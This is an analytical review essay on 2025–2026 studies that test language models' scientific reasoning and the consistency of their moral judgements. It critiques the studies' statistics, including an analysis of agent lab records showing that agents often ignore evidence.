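Song and colleagues also had models work on eight projects, proposing hypotheses, receiving results from a simulation or other calculation, and trying again. GPT-5 did not repeat its high score for synthesis planning in these projects. The models' multi-step routes often contained invalid molecules or reactions, and the models did not outperform traditional software.

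The opposite happened with compounds built around a metal atom. No model was good at questions about their properties, yet within 100 suggestions three models found the compound, out of 1.37 million candidates, whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field. Feedback after each round probably made up for gaps in the models' knowledge, whereas one invalid step can ruin a synthesis.

The four leading models often gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so agreement between models from different companies is less reassuring than agreement between independent experts. Song and colleagues made a separate test from 86 of the questions that models most often got wrong, and most models scored below 0.12 on it. GPT-5-pro reached 0.224, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*. These scores are low partly because the researchers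 chose questions that the models had failed. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

Newer models still had difficulty summarising medical evidence in September 2026. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares models' conclusions with those of 185 published reviews of health research. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, with 0.44 for precision (the share of its factual claims that were right) and 0.45 for recall (the share of the review's claims that it found). Its combined score was 0.411, up from a best of 0.337 when the test first appeared. A second team of human reviewers would also word some conclusions differently, so their score would show how far 0.411 is from expert level.

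### Sorting the steps of an argument

A model might find right answers without being able to identify the kind of inference behind them. *ARCHE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise Peirce's three kinds of inference in real papers. Each model read the introduction to a Nature Communications article, along with points from the abstracts of papers it cited, and rebuilt the argument as a tree. Every step had to link premises to a conclusion and be labelled as deduction, induction or abduction. An abductive step needs an observation and a piece of background knowledge that would explain it. In the salt problem, these are the yellow flame and the fact that sodium turns flames yellow.

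Three models voted on whether each step was valid, and their verdicts matched human judgements more than 88% of the time. Across 70 articles, Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning mode on did best of the ten models, with 41.4% of its steps valid, compared with 15.8% for GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4 covered the largest share of the articles' key concepts, 69.7%, but only 24.2% of its steps were valid.

These scores depend on both logic and labeling. A step with mismatched labels counted as wrong even if its conclusion followed. Many chemists who use abduction every day would also struggle to label it correctly, and Li and colleagues report no scores for scientists on the same task. The test shows that models from 2024 and 2025 were poor at formally analyzing arguments, which is a narrower skill than scientific reasoning.

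### Recognising the right hypothesis

Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, used 1,323 papers from 12 disciplines to test whether models can recognise the hypothesis that experts pursued. For each paper, they gave models the background, the research question and 16 hypotheses, including the paper's own. GPT-5 ranked the paper's own hypothesis first for 16.6% of the papers, compared with the 6% expected from guessing.

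The researchers also used models' internal probabilities to pick hypotheses, without asking the models for an opinion. For each hypothesis, they averaged −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. Models are trained to minimize this same quantity when they learn to predict text. The researchers counted the hypothesis with the lowest average, meaning the least surprising text, as the model's choice. Averaged over seven smaller models and two versions of this score, the method found the right hypothesis 33.0% of the time. The best of the 14 combinations of model and score reached 53.1%, but the researchers picked it after seeing the results.

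This does not yet show that reading a model's probabilities works better than asking it. The researchers asked only GPT-5, whose probabilities they could not read, so the comparison changes the model as well as the method. Asking the seven smaller models too would fix this. The best result also came from Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model that is unlikely to understand 12 disciplines. It may have favored the authors' hypothesis because it fitted the wording of the background more closely than the false ones did. The hypotheses that experts pursued may also be false.

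In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested hypotheses about how changes to a neural network's design affect its accuracy. They could check each hypothesis exactly because existing tables held the results for every design. In one set of tables, 198 of 1,740 possible hypotheses (11%) were true. Claude Sonnet's hypotheses were true 79% of the time when it proposed ten at once, and 83% of the time when it drafted 30 and then chose ten in a separate step.

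Easy claims could produce a high percentage, so Yang and Shi also gave credit for truths that other models did not expect:

R = sum of (T − π) over all the claims

T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the probability that a panel of other models gave the claim, adjusted to match how often such claims are true. A true claim that the panel rated 30% likely adds 0.7, and a false claim with the same rating subtracts 0.3. Choosing in a separate step raised R by 1.77 per run. Most of this gain came from about ten recurring claims, so it may not carry over to other subjects.

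Yang and Shi also tested whether a GPT model used experimental evidence. It did better after reading the results of 100 experiments that needed few resources than after reading the same results in shuffled order, so it was responding to the experiments' findings and not just to a longer prompt.

Their most worrying result came when they had a program adjust the scaffold to earn higher novelty and quality ratings from a model judge. The ratings rose for all three models that wrote hypotheses, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%. They adjusted only one scaffold this way, but the fall is large enough to cast doubt on rankings that depend on a model judge.

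*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports one such ranking. The researchers removed the conclusions from 988 research papers, accident reports and similar documents, then had models propose hypotheses from the remaining facts. Hypotheses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above those drawn from the experts' own documents. The judge compared qualities such as insight and use of evidence, not truth, so a wrong hypothesis could rank above a correct one if it was more impressive.

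### Right answers from the wrong rule

A system can also predict correctly without having found the law behind its predictions. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network of the type used in language models on simulated orbits of planets. It learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. Newton's law explains such orbits with a force between two bodies:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

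Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network a little further to predict this force. This should have been easy if the network had already learned something like Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers looked for a formula that fitted the predicted forces, they got a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems. The network had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits but for little else.

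This contrasts with the small Othello network that developed a representation of the board. Training on prediction can evidently produce a deeper model of a subject, but good predictions do not guarantee it. Vafa's network had seen only orbits, whereas a language model has read about Newton's law and can propose equations and test them. In one of Song and colleagues' projects, language models repeatedly revised equations to fit data from changing physical systems. The models found more accurate equations than PySR, a program widely used to find equations that fit data, especially when the test data differed from the data they had worked with.

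Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested whether reasoning models solve visual analogy puzzles using the intended rules. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The group asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. Some models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text, but Quanta Magazine reports that they could do this with "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Text versions typically represent each colour by a number, so a model might find a rule about the numbers that happens to give the right grid. When given images, models solved far fewer puzzles, but they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the rules when the grids were text and understated it when they were images.

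### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple, argued that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes complex enough. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 moves and fifteen need 32,767. Models solved the small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of discs grew, even when the researchers told them the method.

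Critics soon replied that the largest solutions would exceed the models' output limits, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Alex Lawsen also found that models could write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs. These were serious flaws in the test, but they do not explain every failure. The Apple researchers also saw a model complete long sequences of Tower of Hanoi moves but fail a solvable river-crossing puzzle that needs only eleven moves.

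The dispute was still unresolved in July 2026. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were wrong because of a training quirk in obsolete models, and that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5" do not have the problem. Subbarao Kambhampati thinks that the tests exposed a limit on how many steps a model can follow, and that newer models have moved this limit unevenly without necessarily learning the method. Newer models could solve larger puzzles under either explanation, but under Kambhampati's they would still fail at some greater length, even with enough room to write the answer. Bubeck suggested revisiting the experiments, which would take little effort because a program can check every move.

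## Moral tests that change details which should not matter

A program can check every move in the Tower of Hanoi, but not whether a team of climbers should turn back. It can still check whether a model's advice to the climbers changes with the colour of their tents. Researchers call this a test of invariance. A competent judge gives the same verdict when only irrelevant details change, and a different one when a relevant detail changes enough to make a different choice right.

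### Why the test needs no agreed answer

Suppose a model advises the climbers to turn back if their tents are red and to go on if the tents are blue. If the colour makes no moral difference, at least one answer is wrong. The experimenter can find this error by comparing the two answers, without deciding beforehand which one is correct.

The comparison even gives a minimum error rate, because every reversed pair contains at least one wrong answer:

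minimum share of wrong answers = share of pairs reversed / 2

A model that reverses its verdict in 20% of pairs gets at least 10% of its answers wrong, whichever moral view is correct.

Counting every reversal as a mistake assumes that each case has a single right answer. If the reasons on both sides are equally strong, a sensible person might toss a coin. Reversals are therefore stronger evidence of a mistake in clear cases than in close ones. A model's verdict can also change when the question stays the same, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. An experimenter has to repeat the original question to measure how often this happens.

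Stable answers alone prove little, so Haas and colleagues recommend changing relevant details as well. Here, that could mean changing Alex from a climber who may have altitude sickness to a healthy one. Most researchers, however, have focused on changing irrelevant details.

### Option labels and the word "no"

The Moral Machine experiment asks people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) put similar dilemmas to models and found that their preferences broadly matched people's, such as sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated the experiment with one of the models, Llama 2 7B, and at first got almost the same results. Renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" then reversed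 nearly all of the model's apparent preferences. It now either gave no valid answer or picked (B), almost regardless of who would die.

A model that always picks the same label should show no preference about the victims. Oh and Demberg traced such models' apparent preferences to the program that generated the dilemmas, which distributed the victims unevenly between the two options. Picking Case 1 meant favouring the larger group about 75% of the time and favouring pets over humans about 75% of the time. A model that tended to answer "Case 1" would therefore seem to have both preferences. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) later found that larger models came closer to human preferences, but it used the same prompts and labels for all 52 models.

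Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of dilemmas and gave it to four models in 16 versions, which differed in labels, order, punctuation and minor wording. The most consistent of the four, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer in all 16 versions for only 12.61% of the dilemmas. This standard is demanding, since a model that gave its usual answer 90% of the time, independently in each version, would meet it for only about 19% of dilemmas (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19). One rewording also asked which case was better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving", which is arguably a different question.

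The results are more informative for dilemmas in which the two groups differed in only one respect. Oh and Demberg compared the answers to three prompts at a time. Random answers would disagree in 75% of such comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B was fairly consistent on choices where most people see a moral difference. Its answers disagreed in 16% of comparisons when the choice was between humans and pets, and in 22% when it was between more and fewer people. When the choice was between men and women, where most people would say there is no moral difference, its answers were close to random, disagreeing in 70% of comparisons.

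These results are not enough to support Oh and Demberg's conclusion that current models are incapable of complex moral reasoning. In a further test, one option killed nobody, and Llama 3.1 70B chose it 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with letters. It evidently understood the task and responded to a decisive reason. The smaller models' failures are harder to interpret, because a habit of picking one label can hide whatever moral ability a model has.

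The wording of a yes-or-no question can matter too. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on the same dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The models included GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and the first study used a representative US sample of 285 people, according to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. In dilemmas that set the greater good against a moral rule, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than the people.

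Many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so a preference for inaction is not clearly a mistake. The second bias, a tendency to answer "no", is harder to defend. In a study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o had this tendency, even when the question described the same physical action differently, while the people did not. For example, if a doctor can either switch off a machine or leave it on, "Should she switch it off?" and "Should she leave it on?" are questions about a single choice, so a model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself.

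### Retold stories and unrelated ones

Everyday conflicts give a model more details to consider than a choice between two groups of pedestrians. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite them in various ways. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault.

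Small edits, such as changing the weather or dropping a sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. But the models' verdicts also changed in 4% to 13% of cases when the same question was simply repeated, so the edits themselves may have had almost no effect. Retelling the story from a neutral point of view, in the first or third person, changed 24.3% of the verdicts.

It is debatable whether the point of view is irrelevant. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten stories and found that all kept the central conflict. But a reader may reasonably discount a story whose narrator wants to look good, and a neutral retelling removes some of the clues. Other edits added evidence. When the narrator admitted having reacted the same way before, the models blamed the narrator more, as many people would.

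Changing how the question was asked made the largest difference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 1,200 of the stories and varied whether the explanation came before the verdict, where the instructions appeared, and whether there were any. Only 35.7% of the verdicts were the same under all three ways of asking. This figure probably exaggerates the inconsistency, because without instructions the models gave ordinary advice, which another model had to translate into one of five verdicts. When two people did the same for 100 answers, chosen to include extra ambiguous ones, they agreed on the exact verdict 66% of the time, but on whether the narrator was to blame 89% of the time. Some of the apparent reversals may therefore be smaller differences, such as whether the narrator alone was at fault or everyone was.

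In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put an unrelated story before a moral case without changing the case itself. They used pleasant stories, such as a picnic with a loved one, neutral ones, such as brushing out a stiff hairdo after a party, and unpleasant ones, such as a foul-smelling drunk grabbing the reader's sleeve outside a train station. The word "Later" then introduces the moral question. The table gives the average probability of each answer.

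| Model and answer | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B chooses the moral option in a clear case | 96% | 74% | 75% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 chooses the moral option in a clear case | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 calls everyday behaviour "wrong" | 55% | 47% | 61% | 87% |

Shaw and colleagues report that distracting stories placed before a moral question moved judgements by 30% or more in some cases. Among questions with a clear answer, the 30-point shift occurred in a very small Llama model. A neutral story lowered its score by 21 points and an unpleasant one by 30, so emotion explains only part of the shift. GPT-4.1 hardly changed on the clear questions, but on those with no obvious answer its choices shifted by 10 to 11 points on average, whether the story was neutral or unpleasant.

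GPT-4.1's verdicts on other people's everyday behaviour are better evidence of a problem. An unpleasant story raised the probability of a "wrong" verdict by 32 points, while a neutral story raised it by only 6, so the unpleasantness itself seems to have made its verdicts harsher.

Some of the other shifts may come from the wording of the question, since the tests of moral choice asked what "you" would do, not what you should do. Qwen3-4B's chain of thought included the possibility that the unpleasant experience might have put the user in a bad mood. This is poor moral reasoning but a sensible prediction of behaviour, and asking what the person ought to do would show whether the model's answer was a moral judgement or a prediction. Turning on reasoning did not help this small model much. Telling models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help either, and made two of them more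 sensitive to those circumstances.

### Whether a model's choices fit a ranking

A model can also contradict itself across several cases without reversing its verdict on any of them. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Do large language models rank moral values?* with an army that can strike any of three targets for the same military benefit. Striking A would make civilians watch enemy soldiers die, striking B would damage an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a religious site.

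Suppose a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. It might give a sensible reason each time. But let u be a number for how wrong each strike is. The three judgements then require

u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)

and no number can be greater than itself. The model cannot have been choosing by how wrong each strike is, because no ranking fits its choices. A set of choices without such circles is called transitive.

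For the actual test, Wasson and colleagues used one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing. Each violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, loyalty, authority, liberty and sanctity. The model read two descriptions and had to say which was morally worse. One pair consisted of a boy setting traps to kill stray cats and a US ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. Seven descriptions make 21 pairs. Five language models each judged 21 pairs at six levels of severity and in two orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output, so they did not have to repeat the questions.

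Since these choices are probabilities, the researchers had to decide what counts as following a ranking. They used three mathematical models of choice:

- The weak utility model requires one ranking of the seven wrongs. In every pair, the language model must pick the higher-ranked wrong as worse with a probability of at least 50%.
- The high certainty model is the same, but with a probability of at least 90%.
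- The general random utility model allows several rankings. The language model behaves as if it drew one of them at random for each choice, so its probabilities have to fit some mixture of rankings.

The third is not a looser version of the first. Suppose a language model always picks A over B and B over C. Every ranking in the mixture must then put A above C, which implies that the language model always picks A over C. If it does so only half the time, it satisfies the weak utility model but not the mixture.

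| Language model | Weak utility, sets passed of 12 | High certainty | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

These results are mediocre but much better than chance. Only 0.24% of all possible patterns of pairwise choices among seven items are transitive, so a model that chose at random from each pair would almost never pass even the weakest test.

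The order of presentation had a large effect. Swapping the two situations in every pair changed the ranking, or changed which choices prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Nothing changed in three of GPT-5.2's six comparisons, and when its ranking did change, only one or two pairs of neighbours traded places. Grok's ranking changed much more at one level of severity. It first ranked physical harm, in the form of swerving to run over a squirrel, as the worst of the seven wrongs, but ranked it sixth when the pairs were reversed.

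A preference for a position could explain such cases. If the pairs follow a fixed list, a model that always picks the first situation will produce a perfectly transitive ranking in the order of the list, and reversing each pair will reverse the ranking. Some rankings by Gemini, Grok and Llama 4 did almost reverse, so a few of the 36 passes may reflect a preference for position rather than a view about wrongness.

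Wasson and colleagues ran all five models with reasoning switched off, because the method needs an answer in the first token. They leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more orderly. They also had to exclude Claude, because its developer does not provide token probabilities.

### How averaging can create a ranking

Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before describing its values. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both the weak utility model and the mixture of rankings. All four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad, much as most people did in an earlier study. Gemini's average fitted a mixture of rankings even though none of its 12 sets did.

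An invented example with the three targets shows how an average can produce a ranking that the model never followed.

| Judgement | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse than B | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| B is worse than C | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| A is worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Ranking, worst first | A, B, C | B, C, A | B, A, C |

The averaged rankings of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also match none of the rankings each model gave in its individual sets. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but its averaged ranking is identical to the one it gave in two of its sets.

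Averaging the two orders can help when a model favours whichever situation comes first, because it cancels that bias and may reveal a weaker preference. Four models from different companies are unlikely to have produced nearly the same averaged ranking by chance. But the ranking may simply reflect how serious each act was, because human raters had judged the example of physical harm more severe than the example of disloyalty at every level. Averaging the two orders separately at each level of severity would remove the effect of position without mixing different situations.

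### MORPH-1K and stable lists of reasons

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic result, from some of the researchers who had earlier found that clutter made models worse at identifying relevant facts. It introduces MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 moral cases about personal, professional and wider social life. In one case, Anika's relatives divide up the care of their elders at a family ritual, and she wants to use a paid agency instead. Her father thinks the ritual binds the family together, but she thinks it puts pressure on the women.

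The models had to list every morally relevant feature of each case, with and without three kinds of noise. The first was a story from Shaw and colleagues' collection, placed before the case. The second was irrelevant detail within the case, such as a ticking clock and creaking chairs in Anika's living room. The third was an unrelated earlier conversation with a chatbot. The test covered eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all set to a high level of reasoning.

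To compare the lists, the researchers used a program that converts a text into 4,096 numbers representing its meaning. If a and b are the lists of numbers for two texts, their similarity is

similarity = a · b / (|a| × |b|)

The score is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and lower when they diverge. For each feature in one answer, the program finds the most similar feature in the other answer, then averages these scores. Kilov and colleagues also compared each model's answers across 500 pairs of unrelated cases, which gave a floor of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. A score near the floor would mean that noise had changed an answer as much as switching to a different case.

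Average similarity between the clean and noisy versions was 0.80 to 0.86, and every model stayed at least about 0.16 above its floor. The number of features changed significantly in most comparisons, but Kilov and colleagues think the models were mainly splitting the same content into features differently. A model with only half a billion parameters scored at or below the floor in several conditions, which shows that the measure can detect failure.

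Kilov and colleagues warn that a model could pass by giving the same generic answer to every case. But such a model would also give similar answers to unrelated cases, so its floor would be high too. The gap between the scores and the floors is some evidence that the models responded to the content of each case, which an invariance test also needs to show.

### What a similarity score can miss

The study gives a floor for bad scores, but it doesn't measure how two answers to the same clean case would score against each other. They would also score below 1, because models word their answers differently each time. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 0.86 with noise and had a floor of 0.60. If two clean answers would also score 0.86, the noise had no effect on the score. If they would score 0.97, the noise lowered the score nearly a third of the way to the floor. Comparing two clean runs would be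 an easy way to find out.

The average can also stay high when a model misses the most important feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of the clean version of the case of the woman whose father has fallen on the stairs and twice asks her what day it is. In the noisy version it keeps nine of them, with a similarity of 0.88 each, but misses the repeated question, whose closest match scores only 0.60. The average is 0.852, well above the floor, although the model has overlooked the sign of a head injury. Texts on the same subject can also score as similar when they disagree, for example about whether a patient consented. Human readers could check a sample of the lists for both problems.

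### How lists can be stable while verdicts change

MORPH-1K measures which features a model names, whereas most of the other tests measure its verdict. A model can name the same features every time and still change its verdict if it weighs them slightly differently. For example, if the reasons for acting have a total weight of 51 and the reasons against have a total weight of 50, adding two points to the reasons against reverses the verdict.

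This fits the pattern in the other studies. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that edits were most likely to change the verdict when the model's verdicts were already inconsistent, particularly when no one was clearly to blame. Shaw and colleagues' stories moved GPT-4.1's choices much more in hard cases than in clear ones. But close calls cannot explain every change. A model that answers "no" to both forms of a question is responding to the word rather than the balance of reasons, and a near tie does not explain why the squirrel fell five places in Grok's ranking.

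The studies also used different models. Those in MORPH-1K were newer than most of the others and reasoned at length before answering, while Wasson and colleagues' models had to answer immediately. But Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that deliberating first brought only limited gains in stability, which suggests that reasoning may not be enough. Researchers could ask the eight MORPH-1K models for verdicts as well as features, with and without the noise. If only the verdicts changed, the weakness would be in weighing the features rather than finding them.

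### Order and framing effects in people

People also respond to details that should not matter. Wasson and colleagues cite experiments in which the order of the cases or the wording of the question changed people's moral judgements. Shaw and colleagues mention studies in which people were more helpful near a pleasant smell, such as cinnamon rolls, and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics dispute whether such experiments are valid. Hardly anyone concludes from these results that people cannot reason about morality, so inconsistent judgements do not by themselves show that models cannot.

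Fewer studies compare models with people directly, and their results are mixed. In *A moral Turing test*, 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5 responded to the same dilemmas. The models reproduced the well-known human tendency to be less willing to sacrifice one person to save several if they have to push the victim themselves. This tendency may not be a mistake, since some philosophers think that the manner of killing matters. Cheung and colleagues found that people and models shared a bias toward inaction, but that only the models had a bias toward answering "no". Oh and Demberg cite a study of opinion surveys in which typing errors changed models' answers, although such errors are known to have little effect on people's answers.

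Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether order and wording affect models more than people. In their field, people's moral choices have passed tests of transitivity, but those experiments had to estimate each person's probabilities from repeated answers. Giving people the same pairs in both orders would allow a closer comparison with the 26 changes out of 30.

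## Records of how AI agents test hypotheses and revise beliefs

A model can make the mistake of changing its verdict because of an irrelevant detail. Agents doing science can make the opposite mistake, seeing a decisive result and ignoring it. The record of an agent's work can reveal this even if the final answer doesn't.

In April 2026, Ríos-García and colleagues studied records of how AI agents test hypotheses and revise beliefs, and concluded that current agents carry out scientific procedures without reasoning scientifically. The records contain some clear lapses, but the study's percentages are weaker evidence than they look, and later experiments suggest that a good scaffold can prevent more of the lapses than the study concluded.

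### Eight kinds of laboratory work

The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. In four, the agent mainly has to carry out a known procedure: simulating molecules, building models of catalyst surfaces, training a program to predict a material's properties, or operating an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a fine probe. In three others, it has to form and test hypotheses to identify ions in a solution, work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, or infer a hidden network of resistors from electrical measurements. Planning the synthesis of a molecule falls between these two kinds of task.

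The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each ran with two simple scaffolds. ReAct prompts the model to write out its thoughts along with its actions, and the other scaffold just lets it call tools. The best agents scored close to perfect on some of the known procedures. On the hardest versions of the ion and molecule tasks, the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%.

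### How a record becomes a graph

Suppose an agent adds hydrochloric acid to an unknown solution and a white precipitate forms. (The example is invented, but the study's agents had tools for each step.) Silver and lead would both do this. The agent proposes silver and adds ammonia, which dissolves silver chloride but not lead chloride. The precipitate stays, so the agent rules out silver and switches to lead. It then adds potassium iodide, sees the bright yellow of lead iodide and settles on lead.

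Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps of the real records. In this record, the proposal of silver is a hypothesis, adding ammonia is a test, the undissolved precipitate is evidence, the conclusion that this rules out silver is a judgement, the switch to lead is an update, and settling on lead is a commitment. Claude then joined the steps with arrows, for example from a hypothesis to its test, from a test to its result, and from the old hypothesis to the new one. It had to support every label and arrow with a quotation from the record.

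A program can then find good and bad habits as patterns in the graph. If the agent had looked at the undissolved precipitate and answered "silver" anyway, no arrow would lead from that observation to anything later, and the program would count the evidence as ignored. A hypothesis with no arrow to a test counts as an untested claim.

The graphs covered 619 records, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*

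| Pattern | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Some evidence ignored | 68% |
| Some hypothesis never tested | 53% |
| No hypothesis ever revised | 71% |
| A hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 26% |
| One hypothesis tested in several independent ways | 7% |

Agents formed hypotheses from evidence in 65% of the records, so they were better at starting an inquiry than at following it through. They often ignored evidence in both types of task, in 82% of the records where the task followed a known procedure and 60% of those where it called for hypotheses. They seldom tested a hypothesis in several ways in either type. Ríos-García and colleagues infer that agents use the same style of reasoning for every task.

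Some failures to use evidence are hard to excuse. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester. A simulated spectrum of that ester had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then attributed the mismatch to simulation errors and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway. In another case, it obtained a list of 20 possible structures that included the correct one, but then guessed at structures without using the list.

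### Why the percentages overstate the problem

The 68% is the share of records in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, and an agent has many chances to do so in a long record. An agent that received 20 results per record and had only a 5% chance of ignoring each one would ignore at least one in about 64% of its records (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The figures for each model suggest that the number of chances affects the share.

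| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence ignored | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Some hypothesis never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No hypothesis ever revised | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revised after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests | 13% | 2% | 6% |

Claude was the most successful of the three models and the most likely to revise a hypothesis, but it had the worst figure for ignoring evidence. It also tended to make the most tool calls, which gave it more opportunities to ignore a result.

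Agents don't need to respond to every result. The labelling instructions class every tool response as evidence, which seems to include confirmation that a file has been copied. This could explain why the rate was highest for known procedures, which involve a lot of file handling. Claude was also told to leave out any arrow it was unsure of, and a missing arrow counts against the agent.

The revision figures have a different problem, which is that they include records in which the agent had no need to revise. The 71% includes some in which the first hypothesis was correct, and the 26% is a share of all records rather than of those in which evidence contradicted a hypothesis. A fairer measure would be how often agents revised the hypotheses that the evidence contradicted. Claude's rate on that measure might be well above 41%, since only 23% of its records contain a contradiction that it left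 unrepaired, though a record can contain both a revision and an unrepaired contradiction. The text of the appendix gives revision rates of 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, much lower than those in its table. The table is more credible because its figures average 25%, close to the overall 26%.

Using a model to label the records is a smaller worry. Three experts reviewed the labels and arrows in 25 records and agreed with Claude 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with one another (92.6%). They were checking Claude's work, not labelling the records from scratch. When one expert objected to an item, the others seldom did, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.067 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The check is good evidence that Claude's labels were mostly right, but weaker evidence that it found every arrow.

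An agent may also respond to a result without writing anything about it, and a graph can only contain what the agent wrote. Whether the written steps produce the answer is a separate question. When a record grew too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold cut earlier tool responses to 100 characters, so some agents may have lost evidence before they could use it.

### The missing comparison with scientists

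N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the study's senior authors, told Science News that human scientists revisit their initial ideas and change their minds when necessary, whereas AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even when the evidence against it is clear. The study's reported results include no scientists working on the same tasks, so the comparison is with a description of how science should work, and many human scientists would fall short of it too. A chemist who runs six tests, for example, may well ignore one result or stick with a first guess that happens to be right.

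Comparable data on people are hard to find, so nobody knows whether 26% is low by human standards. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) notes that a published paper usually presents only the path that worked, and that even a careful laboratory notebook captures only part of the reasoning. Chemistry students could supply a baseline by thinking aloud while using the same simulated laboratory.

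The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi went further than the data when he told Science News that systems based on language models cannot think through events as people do. The article illustrates his claim with videos of a man who lets go of one end of a pen and holds it level by the other. ChatGPT had predicted that the loose end would drop, and after watching the video it insisted that the end had dropped. This is a striking failure to update, but a model that revised its hypothesis in 41% of records can evidently update some of the time. Krishnan concludes that agents are best suited to well-defined tasks for now.

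### How much the scaffold matters

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the models and that better scaffolds alone cannot repair it. Part of their case is statistical. For each domain they asked the models separate questions about knowledge and reasoning, then estimated each model's ability with a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

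Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The researchers used these abilities, along with the task, the scaffold and the amount of detail in the tool descriptions, to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, the task and its difficulty for 30.1%, and the scaffold for only 1.5%.

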